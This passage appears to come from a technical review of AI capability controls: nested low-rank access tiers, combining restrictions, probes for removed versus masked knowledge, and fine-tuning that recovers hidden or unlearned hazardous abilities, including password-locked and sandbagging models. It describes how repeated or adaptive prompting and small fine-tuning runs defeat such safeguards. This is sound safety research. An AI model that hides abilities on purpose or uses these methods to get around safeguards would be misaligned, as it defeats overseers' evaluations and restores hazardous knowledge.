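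That is too strong. The penalty almost guarantees that the kept subjects survive. A three-point drop in one of them lowers the score by 100 × 0.02 = 2 points, while reducing chemistry from 50% to 25%, the level of guessing, raises it by only 0.5. The search would reject nearly any combination that visibly damaged those subjects, so the damage could only show up in abilities that the score leaves out. A search over many combinations also tends to find ones that suit the questions it uses. When Vanagas and colleagues ran a similar search on hazardous-knowledge questions and held out half of them, the suppression on the held-out half was at best about half as large as on the questions the search used.

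Vanagas and colleagues also correct a flaw in the score. On four-option questions, a model with no chemistry knowledge should get about 25% right by guessing. To get only 10% right, it has to identify the correct answers and avoid them. The original score counts this drop below 25% as more successful suppression, although it is evidence that the model still has the knowledge. Their version gives no extra credit for drops below the level of guessing.

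### Is the ability gone at a low rank?

Rauba and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B and the bracket task with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activations. They told the model to refuse to answer and write a poem about the moon instead, which brought its accuracy down to about chance. At ranks of 512 and above, the probe still predicted the right answer from the final layer nearly as often as the model gave it under a normal prompt, so the instruction had masked the ability. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did little better than chance, and so did the model under a normal prompt.

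This is good evidence that an extreme cut removes information, which a refusal doesn't do. But 64 is only about 3% of the full rank. The lowest level in the comparison of rules was twice as high, and the model still scored 87% on brackets there. The test therefore shows removal at a level where the model has become useless for the task, and gives little evidence about the higher levels that a company would want to offer. The probe also covers only the last layer and can detect only information that a weighted sum of the activations reveals.

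There may be a limit to how clean any such separation can be. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves that there is a trade-off between making a representation (the list of numbers into which a model turns its input) useful for its intended task and preventing it from leaking other information. The result concerns someone who can inspect the representation, so it applies most directly to stolen or published weights. It is also a reason to doubt that a developer can keep college biology fully intact while removing everything a neighbouring topic needs.

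### Does less computation mean less danger?

Limiting computation reduces danger only if dangerous requests are among the hard ones. Some probably are, such as designing a new pathogen or chaining several software flaws into an attack. But a person might also do harm with a short fact or a standard recipe that the model has seen many times in training, and recalling it may need little of the network. The difficulty of bracket strings can be measured, but nobody has a similar scale for harmful requests, and how hard a request is for a person may not match the rank the model needs to answer it.

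Research on ordinary compression, which shrinks models to save memory, shows that the order in which abilities fail depends on the method. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models. The models kept broad academic knowledge better than obscure knowledge, particularly when the compression set half of the weights to zero. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that this kind of pruning, and distillation into a smaller model, damaged knowledge more than reasoning. If nested networks behaved the same way, a low tier might lose rare laboratory details and keep textbook knowledge. That would help somewhat against an expert attacker and hardly at all against a beginner. But neither paper studied nested networks, whose training may change the order in which abilities fail.

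A smaller slice may also lose some of the model's good behaviour. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compressed two language models with standard low-rank methods. The compressed models protected personal details from earlier in a conversation less well, treated groups of people less equally, and were worse at judging whether everyday actions are wrong. Adding examples to the prompt recovered only part of the loss in moral judgement. However, the compressed models were generally more robust to inputs altered to mislead them. Refusing a harmful request also depends on the network's computation, so a company should check that its low tier still refuses as reliably as the full model.

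Lowering a matrix's rank can also raise accuracy. Vanagas and colleagues found increases of up to 4.3 points in 383 of 2,016 measurements, each taken after lowering the rank of a single matrix. This is consistent with the nesting proof, which covers the outputs a layer can produce, not whether a higher rank gives a better output for a particular question.

Rauba and colleagues describe privilege as an operational proxy and do not assume a one-to-one relation between a rank and a capability. They add that cutting one layer may not remove an ability entirely, since the computation behind it may be spread over several layers.

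### Repeated and adaptive prompting

A user with query access can try again. If a model gives a forbidden answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to get past a safeguard independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Rauba and colleagues use this calculation to criticise safeguards that work only on outputs, and argue that repeated querying cannot recover what a lower privilege level suppresses.

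That argument holds only if p is zero at the lower level. A language model's output layer gives every possible token some probability, however small, in a slice as well as in the whole network. A lower rank can make p smaller. If it reduced p from 1% to 0.01%, the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts for the same 63% chance. That makes the attack usefully harder, particularly if the company limits the number of queries, but not impossible.

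Ordinary compression again provides some evidence. Ning and colleagues asked compressed models to write short programs and counted successes on the first attempt and within a hundred attempts. Pruning clearly reduced first-attempt success, but repeated sampling still found some working programs that the first attempt missed. Repeated sampling suits programming because a user can run each program to see whether it works. A user with a hundred different laboratory protocols has no such quick test, so repetition should help less.

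An attacker can also adapt the prompt to the slice, for example by splitting a hard question into easy ones or pasting in facts the slice has lost. According to the paper's impact statement, suppressed capabilities "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning", to an unknown extent. The paper presents the method as a tool for use alongside other safeguards. A hosting company can prevent fine-tuning by not offering it, but users can still write clever prompts. Before relying on a tier, the company would need to have skilled people attack the model at that tier, making many attempts with prompts tailored to it.

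Rauba and colleagues also warn that the same mechanism could enable opaque censorship or discriminatory access tiers. The risk is greater than with refusals because users can see a refusal. Someone who gets a poor answer from a low-rank slice can't tell whether the question was hard, the model is weak, or the company has put them in a lower tier. The authors recommend that companies be open about such controls, monitor them, and assess how they affect different groups of users.

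## What happens when restrictions are combined, or users pool their answers?

A user under two restrictions usually gets less of each forbidden subject, but may also lose permitted abilities that neither restriction damages alone. If users under different restrictions pool their answers, the group gets at least as much as the member who could get the most alone. Vanagas and colleagues proved versions of both results and tested restrictions on two small language models. The restrictions were weak on their main model, where even the strongest combination left most of the hazardous knowledge available through ordinary questions.

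Combined restrictions and pooled answers are both simple to handle with a single ordered set of ranks, like the one Rauba and colleagues used to compare rules. A user under two limits gets the lower rank, and a group gets the rank of its highest member. Restrictions on particular subjects have no such order, so comparing ranks isn't enough to combine them.

### One level for each component

In what Vanagas and colleagues call capability-gated deployment, a company serves everyone with one set of weights and assigns each user a configuration, which sets a separate rank for each component. A component here is one weight matrix in an MLP block. Their main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 blocks with three such matrices each, for a total of 84 components. With ten possible ranks for each component, there are 10⁸⁴ configurations.

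Two operations combine configurations. The meet takes the lower of the two levels at every component, and describes one user under both restrictions. The join takes the higher level at every component, and stands for two users who pool their answers. Suppose a model has only two components, each with levels from 1 to 10:

| Configuration | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 10 |
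| Biology restriction | 3 | 10 |
| Chemistry restriction | 10 | 4 |
| Meet: one user under both | 3 | 4 |
| Join: two users, one under each | 10 | 10 |

The join in this example is the full model, because the two restrictions lower different components.

The order of the restrictions doesn't matter, since the lower of 3 and 10 is 3 either way. Most ways of modifying a language model lack this property. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tests 417 combinations of knowledge editing, compression and unlearning, and finds that the order often changes the result a great deal. For example, pruning a model after editing its facts destroyed the edits much faster than pruning it first.

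### What a group can get

A group of users, or one person with two accounts, can send each question to the account best able to answer it, so the group's accuracy in any subject is at least that of its best account. No restriction inside the model can stop a vetted virologist from passing answers to a friend. A company can therefore hope to withhold a subject from a group only if it withholds that subject from every account in the group.

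Suppose a company bars two users from biology, but lowers component 1 for one and component 2 for the other. Each restriction might work alone, yet the join of the two configurations is the full model. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require a company to test the forbidden subject at the join as well as at each user's own configuration.

Testing the joined model is sensible, but its performance isn't a proven upper limit on what users can achieve by pooling their answers. The group has only the answers from two weaker models, which could be less or more useful than running the joined model. If each user gets a different half of a test right, and they can tell which answers to trust, together they get everything right. The proofs don't guarantee that the joined model would do as well.

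A company can avoid the worst case by giving the same biology restriction to everyone it bars from biology. Call that restriction B, and suppose one user also has a chemistry restriction, C, while another has a cybersecurity restriction, D. Taking the lower and higher levels at each component gives

join(meet(B, C), meet(B, D)) = meet(B, join(C, D))

The right-hand side is never higher than B at any component, so the join still includes the whole biology restriction, whatever C and D are. The company would lose this protection if it searched for a new biology restriction for each customer.

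In the experiments, restrictions cancel easily when joined. The cybersecurity restriction for Qwen3-1.7B shares no components with the biology or the chemistry restriction, so its join with either is exactly the full model. The biology and chemistry restrictions share two components, and their join lowers only those two.

### The security theorem

The theorem for a user under two restrictions depends on an assumption called monotone elicitation: lowering the level of any component never raises the model's average accuracy in the forbidden subject. The proof is then short. The meet is at or below each restriction at every component. By the assumption, accuracy at the meet can be no higher than accuracy under either restriction alone:

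accuracy(meet of A and B) ≤ the lower of accuracy(A) and accuracy(B)

So if one restriction holds biology close to the guessing level, adding others will keep it there.

Nested ranks do not establish the assumption, because the parts of a matrix that a lower rank deletes may have been making the model's answers worse. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reduced the rank of a matrix in a single layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a set of facts rose from 13.3% to 24.1% with no further training. The smallest parts of the matrix, which this removed, had been pushing the model towards common words such as "the" or towards wrong answers of the right kind.

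The facts that benefited were mostly ones that appear rarely in the training data. This is a problem for access tiers, because obscure technical details are among the things a developer would most want to withhold. Larger cuts can also improve performance. *TELL-TALE* (2025) reports accuracy gains in five models after removing whole layers chosen to suit the task. The researchers in both studies were looking for cuts that would help, while a developer looks for cuts that suppress performance. Even so, the results conflict with the theorem's assumption that no cut helps.

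Vanagas and colleagues found 383 increases among their 2,016 single-matrix measurements, which contradict the assumption in their own model too. The assumption is therefore false as stated, and the theorem describes a tendency. The increases were typically about one point, much smaller than the violation in GPT-J, perhaps because nested training prepares the model to run at lower ranks.

### Why no such theorem exists for utility

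A company also wants to know how much combining restrictions will damage the subjects it means to keep. There is no general limit on this damage, even under the same assumption, because two restrictions can each reduce the model's confidence in an answer too little to change it, but together reduce it enough to do so.

On a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option a score and picks the highest. The margin is the correct option's score minus the best wrong option's score, so the answer is right whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose the correct option scores 5.0 and the best wrong one 4.0, and each of two cuts reduces the margin by 0.6:

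| Setting | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.0 | Right |
| First cut only | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Right |
| Second cut only | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Right |
| Both cuts | 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Wrong |

The two effects add up, with no interaction between the cuts. If every question in a test had this margin, accuracy would stay at 100% after either cut alone and fall to zero after both. No formula based on the two separate losses can therefore guarantee a limit on the combined loss. The same addition helps the company when the subject is forbidden, because it wants those answers to flip.

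In SmolLM2-1.7B, the second model in the study, no single restriction changed accuracy in subjects far from the forbidden ones by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. The effect was milder in Qwen3-1.7B. Of 92 questions in neighbouring subjects that the model answered correctly under the biology restriction alone and under the chemistry restriction alone, it got 3 wrong when both were applied together.

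A company can deal with this by testing every combination it intends to use. Testing many settings of one model takes far less compute than training a separate model for each. Measuring twelve configurations of SmolLM2 took about seven minutes. The tests need to cover whatever the company wants to preserve, since Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that a general score such as MMLU poorly predicts how well two changes work together.

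### How the experiment worked

Vanagas and colleagues first converted each model's MLP matrices to nested form and trained the converted model. Rauba and colleagues had lowered all components to the same rank during this training. Vanagas and colleagues alternated such steps with steps that lowered only one to three components, because these are closer to the settings used to restrict a subject.

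The subjects to suppress came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions about knowledge that could contribute to serious harm. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The seven subjects to keep came from MMLU. Three were neighbouring subjects (college biology, chemistry and computer science) and four were distant ones (philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics).

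The next step was a search for one restriction per hazardous subject. The search used a mathematical estimate to pick out promising components, measured the effect of lowering them, and built up combinations, which it ranked with the corrected version of the score Rauba and colleagues had used. To preserve fluency, each restriction could raise the model's perplexity on general text by at most 10%.

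The most valuable part of the design was splitting every question set in half before any measurement. Vanagas and colleagues used one half for the search and read the results on the other half only once, at the end. This exposes restrictions that work only on the questions used to find them.

### How much the restrictions suppressed

Every restriction was weaker on the held-out half than on the search half. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell in the subject each restriction targeted. A negative number means accuracy rose.

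| Restriction | Qwen3, search half | Qwen3, held-out half | SmolLM2, search half | SmolLM2, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 | −4.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 7.9 | 2.5 |

The chemistry restriction for Qwen3 looked like the search's biggest success, but it lost two thirds of its effect on new questions. The corresponding restriction for SmolLM2 made the model better at hazardous chemistry.

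The next table gives Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the held-out hazardous questions, the change in accuracy on the subjects to keep, and the perplexity relative to the full model.

| Configuration | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Neighbouring subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.1% | 47.8% | 41.6% | 0 | 0 | 1.00× |
| Biology restriction | 61.3% | 43.3% | 41.4% | −1.7 | −2.9 | 1.09× |
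| Chemistry restriction | 61.2% | 42.5% | 40.7% | −2.3 | −2.9 | 1.10× |
| Cyber restriction | 61.3% | 42.9% | 42.6% | −0.6 | +1.9 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | 58.3% | 40.9% | 40.1% | −2.9 | −6.0 | 1.18× |
| Biology and cyber | 60.1% | 38.4% | 39.8% | −1.7 | −1.4 | 1.22× |
| Chemistry and cyber | 61.6% | 40.9% | 40.2% | −1.7 | −1.8 | 1.27× |
| All three | 59.0% | 38.8% | 41.3% | −4.1 | −3.7 | 1.37× |
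| Join of biology and chemistry | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.8% | −0.6 | −4.1 | 1.02× |

The lowest biology score in any configuration is 58.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The theorem guarantees that suppression to near 25% will survive further restrictions, so it does not apply to these scores.

The three restrictions also have almost the same effect. Each lowers biology scores by about 4 points and chemistry scores by about 5, whichever subject it was meant to restrict, and none has much effect on cybersecurity. The biology restriction lowers scores in subjects such as philosophy and history by 2.9 points, nearly as much as the 3.8 points for hazardous biology. On the half of the data used for the search, the restrictions had seemed to barely affect the subjects they were meant to preserve. On this evidence, a company could not use them to give one customer biology without cybersecurity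 and another the reverse.

Combining restrictions tended to deepen suppression. In all nine comparisons the table allows between a restriction and a combination containing it, the combination scores lower in the subject the restriction targeted. Vanagas and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 restrictions and 180 records. The combination suppressed less than the single restriction in 102 records on the search half, but in only 35 on the held-out half. This difference makes sense if the single restrictions looked more effective on the search half than they were, because combinations would then appear to lose suppression that never existed.

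The result for SmolLM2 is less clear, because the combination suppressed less in 17 of 36 held-out records, although the typical change was still towards more suppression. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only clear effect was that combining all three restrictions strengthened the suppression of biology. Even in Qwen3, more restrictions don't always mean less knowledge, since adding the chemistry restriction to the biology and cyber pair raised cybersecurity accuracy from 39.8% to 41.3%.

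Every combination in the table breaks the 10% fluency limit. This is expected, because the biology and chemistry restrictions each nearly reach the limit alone, and their effects on fluency roughly multiply (1.09 × 1.10 is about 1.20, close to the measured 1.18). Searching directly for combinations did find some within the limit, so a company would do better to search for the combinations it needs than to combine restrictions found separately.

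### Why cybersecurity resisted

The search found no cybersecurity restriction within the fluency limit. The one that harmed fluency least still raised perplexity by 12%, and it raised cybersecurity accuracy on held-out questions by one percentage point.

To find out why, Vanagas and colleagues lowered each of the 84 components separately to each of its nine reduced levels, for a total of 756 cuts. Among the cuts within the fluency limit, a strong cut reduced answer margins in cybersecurity only about 36% as much as the average for biology and chemistry.

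Part of the explanation is that the model knew little cybersecurity to begin with. Its accuracy of 41.6% on four-option questions was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a cut can't remove an answer that the model never had. Among questions that the full model answered correctly, matched for confidence, cybersecurity was no longer distinguishable from biology, though it was still harder to remove than chemistry. The rest of the explanation is unknown. The knowledge could be spread over many components, or lie in the attention layers, which the method doesn't change. Larger models know much more about cybersecurity, so this result is weak evidence of how hard they would be to restrict.

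### Removed or masked?

To find out whether their restrictions removed knowledge or masked it, Vanagas and colleagues trained a probe to read the correct answer from the final layer. They compared two falls in accuracy:

masking gap = (fall in the model's accuracy) − (fall in the probe's accuracy)

If the model's accuracy and the probe's both fall by 10 points, the gap between the two drops is zero and the restriction has removed the knowledge. If only the model's accuracy falls, the gap is 10 points and the restriction has only masked the knowledge. To measure the gap under pure masking, they scrambled the full model's scores for the four answer letters, which ruins its answers but leaves its knowledge intact. On held-out questions, the gaps for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity restrictions were 13%, 7% and −5% of the gap from scrambling. They concluded that the restrictions remove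 knowledge more than they mask it.

The percentages are misleading because the restrictions had so little effect. If scrambling brings biology accuracy down to guessing, it lowers the full model's score by 40 points. The biology restriction lowered it by 3.8 points. Even if all of that drop were masking, the gap would be only about 10% of the standard (3.8/40), so the measured 13% is about what pure masking would produce.

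The chemistry results look more like removal than masking. Pure masking would give a gap of 23% (5.3/22.8), but the measured gap was 7%. However, the chemistry probe was poor. It read the right answer from the unrestricted model only 34.3% of the time, while the model itself was right 47.8% of the time. Cybersecurity accuracy didn't fall, so there was no drop for removal or masking to explain.

A second test placed a probe after every block. If a restriction removed a subject, the probe's accuracy should drop at the block where the restriction lowers the rank. But the probes could still read the knowledge after every restricted block and at the final layer. This is consistent with the first test, which concerns only the few points of accuracy lost to the restrictions. The model still answered 61% of the biology questions correctly using that final layer, so most of the knowledge had to be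 there.

Simple probes can also miss knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes experiments that used a decoder at each layer of unlearned models to write out full answers instead of choosing a letter. The decoders recovered information that no longer appeared in the models' output, and a model could fail every multiple-choice question while its activations still held the answers. Unlearning works differently from lowering a rank, so the finding may not apply to lower ranks, but a low score from a probe that predicts answer letters is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

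### The failed masking detector

Probes require access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. Vanagas and colleagues hoped that combining restrictions could reveal masking using only queries. If a restriction only masks an ability, adding a second restriction might disturb the mask and bring the ability back, but it should not bring back an ability that was removed. Before looking at the held-out questions, they predicted that restrictions with larger masking gaps would lose more of their suppression when combined with others.

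The correlation was 0.88 on the search half, which would normally count as strong confirmation, and without the held-out half the study would have reported a working detector. On the held-out half, the correlation was −0.39, which is in the wrong direction and not statistically significant with 13 restrictions. Both quantities in the search half came from questions already used to choose the restrictions or train the probes, which was enough on its own to make them agree.

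### What the guarantees cover

All of these results assume that users can only query the model. The company has to check who is asking, apply the right configuration, and keep the weights private. Vanagas and colleagues make no claim about users who can change the weights, for instance by fine-tuning them.

Even for a hosted model, the guarantees apply to average accuracy over a chosen set of questions, and the experiments did not include users who adapt their prompts to a restriction. An attacker needs answers to particular questions, and a restriction that lowers average accuracy may not affect those answers. Vanagas and colleagues leave open whether anyone can prove a worst-case guarantee, which would have to hold for every question a user might ask.

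## How much fine-tuning brings back an ability that was hidden, unlearned or never taught?

A single worked example can bring back an ability that a developer has hidden, and ten can undo most of the effect of a well-known unlearning method. An ability that a model never learned can take far more training to produce. One model trained on filtered data still showed substantial resistance after 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject. None of these studies used nested networks, so we can only infer where nested networks would fall in this range. The amount of training needed also depends heavily on how a study measures recovery.

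### Hidden abilities

Fine-tuning a model to stop doing something often leaves the ability intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they had defined themselves. One model could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the new training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding the difference. The models tended to keep the original ability and learn a small addition to it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Disabling a few weights or neurons brought the original behaviour back, and so did a few steps of further training.

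In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in open models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to perform as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password can confirm that the ability is there, so these models are a good test of whether fine-tuning can recover it without the password.

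For programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one correct solution often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Restoring it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. A whole program gives the model much more to imitate than the answer to a four-option question, which carries at most two bits of information.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from a mediocre model, the locked models recovered only part of their ability, however many solutions they trained on. Training by trial and error, with no example solutions and only a signal of whether each answer was correct, restored most of the programming ability. It largely failed in mathematics because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to learn from. An attacker who can't write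 good examples of a dangerous task, or recognise a good answer, is therefore less able to recover an ability, even one that was only hidden.

Training on one locked subject also tended to unlock others, including subjects locked with different passwords. This is strong evidence that the training elicited abilities the model already had, because solutions to programming problems cannot teach a model mathematics it doesn't know. However, training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

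*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a model ten times larger, with 70 billion parameters. Training on one correct demonstration of the locked task restored full performance in every locked model, but training on tasks that were not locked didn't. A single demonstration sometimes also improved ordinary models with nothing deliberately hidden, so a quick improvement doesn't prove that someone hid an ability.

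Two details suggest that a lock could be somewhat stronger than these results imply. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning, though the amount was still small. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, later trained locked models by a new method. According to the paper's own summary, fine-tuning still unlocked them best, and putting worked examples in the prompt did moderately well. The prompting result matters for hosted models because prompting needs no access to the weights.

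### Measuring recovery in parameters and bits

The number of training examples is a crude measure of how much fine-tuning recovery takes, because one example can be a single letter or a long program. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead counts how many parameters training must change. Fine-tuning only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 is one in 700,000. Changes to so few parameters can hold very little new knowledge, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from what the model already stores.

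The other measure is the one that Donoway and colleagues developed in theory, excess description length. It adds up how much worse the model predicts each training example, when it first meets it, than it will predict fresh examples at the end of training:

EDL = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L*) + … + (Lₙ − L*)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th example and L* is the final loss on examples outside the training set. Suppose that two models both start at a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.5. One has a hidden ability, and its losses run 2.0, 0.6, 0.5 and then stay at 0.5. Its excess loss over L* totals 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 bits. The other has to learn the task, and its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess averages 0.75 bits and totals about 750. Their final losses are identical, but the second model took in several hundred times as much information.

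*Bits That Count*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, supports the distinction with experiments on language models. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough. The tests covered several model families and tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments also linked this difference to whether the model already had the relevant knowledge.

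### Unlearned abilities

Common unlearning methods are almost as easy to reverse as a password lock, even though unlearning is meant to remove an ability, not just hide it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations when a text concerns a hazardous topic. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model away from hazardous answers. For comparison, they trained a version of the model simply to refuse.

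The table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would give 25%.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the safeguard | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 harmless texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| No fine-tuning, certain patterns removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

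The harmless texts came from material the developer would want the model to keep, such as general biology. They did not contain the answers, so the model must still have had the answers stored. The attack in the last row is more direct evidence of this, because it added no knowledge to the weights. RMU did worse here than plain refusal training. With 1,000 harmless texts, all three versions recovered completely.

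These unlearning safeguards were weaker than password locks in one respect, because training on subjects that had not been unlearned was enough to reverse them, while training on unlocked tasks did little to remove the locks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that unlearned content returned after training on separate, harmless data. A company could therefore undo its own safeguard by accident while fine-tuning a model for customer service.

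Newer methods make recovery harder but don't prevent it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method and earlier ones against 200 training steps of eight examples each, and none withstood them. The paper also reports that repeating the unlearning afterwards restores part of its effect. This could help a company that fine-tunes a hosted model for customers, but not once the weights are public, because an attacker won't repeat the unlearning.

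Refusal-style defences also largely failed in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, using many training settings for each attack.

A low recovery figure can also be misleading, because a badly damaged model has trouble learning anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous questions by 27 points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with a variant of it. Some other unlearned versions recovered very little, but their general abilities had collapsed, so nobody would want to use them.

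### Why the held-out-facts test separates elicitation from relearning

A model that improves after training on hazardous texts may be recovering knowledge still in its weights or learning it from the texts. Deeb and Roger rule out the second explanation by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts (T) and testing it on the others (V).

For example, the dates of other events don't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Training on T restores the model's habit of answering, which carries over to V because the same unlearning suppressed both sets.

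This also leads to an exact definition of removal. Suppose the organisation had been founded in 1949 and everything else about the model's training had been the same. If unlearning has removed the date, the unlearned weights should not differ predictably between this case and the real one. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero.

The test needs a control to show that T really doesn't give away V. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and trained a model that had never seen any of them on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. By contrast, unlearned versions of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, returned close to their original accuracy on facts from pre-training. Deeb and Roger express this as a recovery rate:

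recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The earlier figure of at least 88% is this rate for methods that kept the model useful. It slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 80%, a rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 45.4 of 55 points, or 83%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The facts also remained after unlearning strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on other subjects to 25%.

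However, when the model had learned the birth years only by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, which is close to the rate from guessing. Facts from a brief, late stage of training seem easier to remove than facts from pre-training. Many unlearning studies use invented facts for convenience, and Deeb and Roger warn that this may make a method look more robust than it is.

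A high score on V is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low score is weaker evidence that it has gone. If a model hid each fact in a separate place, bringing back the facts in T might not bring back those in V. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide certain people's birth years while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden years was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test detected the hidden knowledge in this case, but it might miss knowledge hidden in a more scattered way.

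*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied the test to a newer unlearning method. The versions of the model with and without the method started from almost the same accuracy on the unlearned facts, which matters because a model that starts lower has more room to improve. Retraining still restored some accuracy with the new method, but less than without it.

### Abilities the model never learned

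Some unlearning methods may come close to matching a model that never saw the unwanted material. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and then retrained on a tenth of what they had unlearned. The best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the unlearned part. However, matching the behaviour of such a model is not enough to prevent faster relearning. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a capable model to behave like one that had never been taught the target ability, and it still regained the ability faster than the other model learned it.

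O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of never-taught models in this group, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents about hazardous biology, using a keyword list and, in one version, a classifier that rechecked some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, with no visible loss of other abilities. It had to remove far more documents than were truly hazardous to miss as few hazardous ones as possible.

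They then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, while earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics.

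This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and they are deliberately less dangerous than real weapons knowledge.

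Filtering also removes facts without removing the ability to use them when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Someone who can find a paper can therefore have such a model explain it. Adding circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied text, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

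According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), fine-tuning a model of biological sequences may restore abilities that developers tried to prevent by leaving out certain data, and a simple probe may find some of the excluded knowledge already in the filtered model. Related training data can teach a model part of a subject that its developer left out.

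### The same absence can look cheap to undo

Never teaching a model a subject can have almost no advantage over unlearning it, as measured by prediction loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match the loss of an unfiltered model. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as an unlearned model. The ratio rose to 13 when the filter also removed individual medical words and phrases from other documents. Many documents on other subjects contain a few medical sentences, and models evidently learn a good deal from them.

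Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test in *DETER* and added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers a model with about 1 billion parameters then needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model.

| Treatment | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 0.10 million |
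| Medical documents removed, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Medical words and phrases removed | 0.23 million |
| Medical documents removed, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

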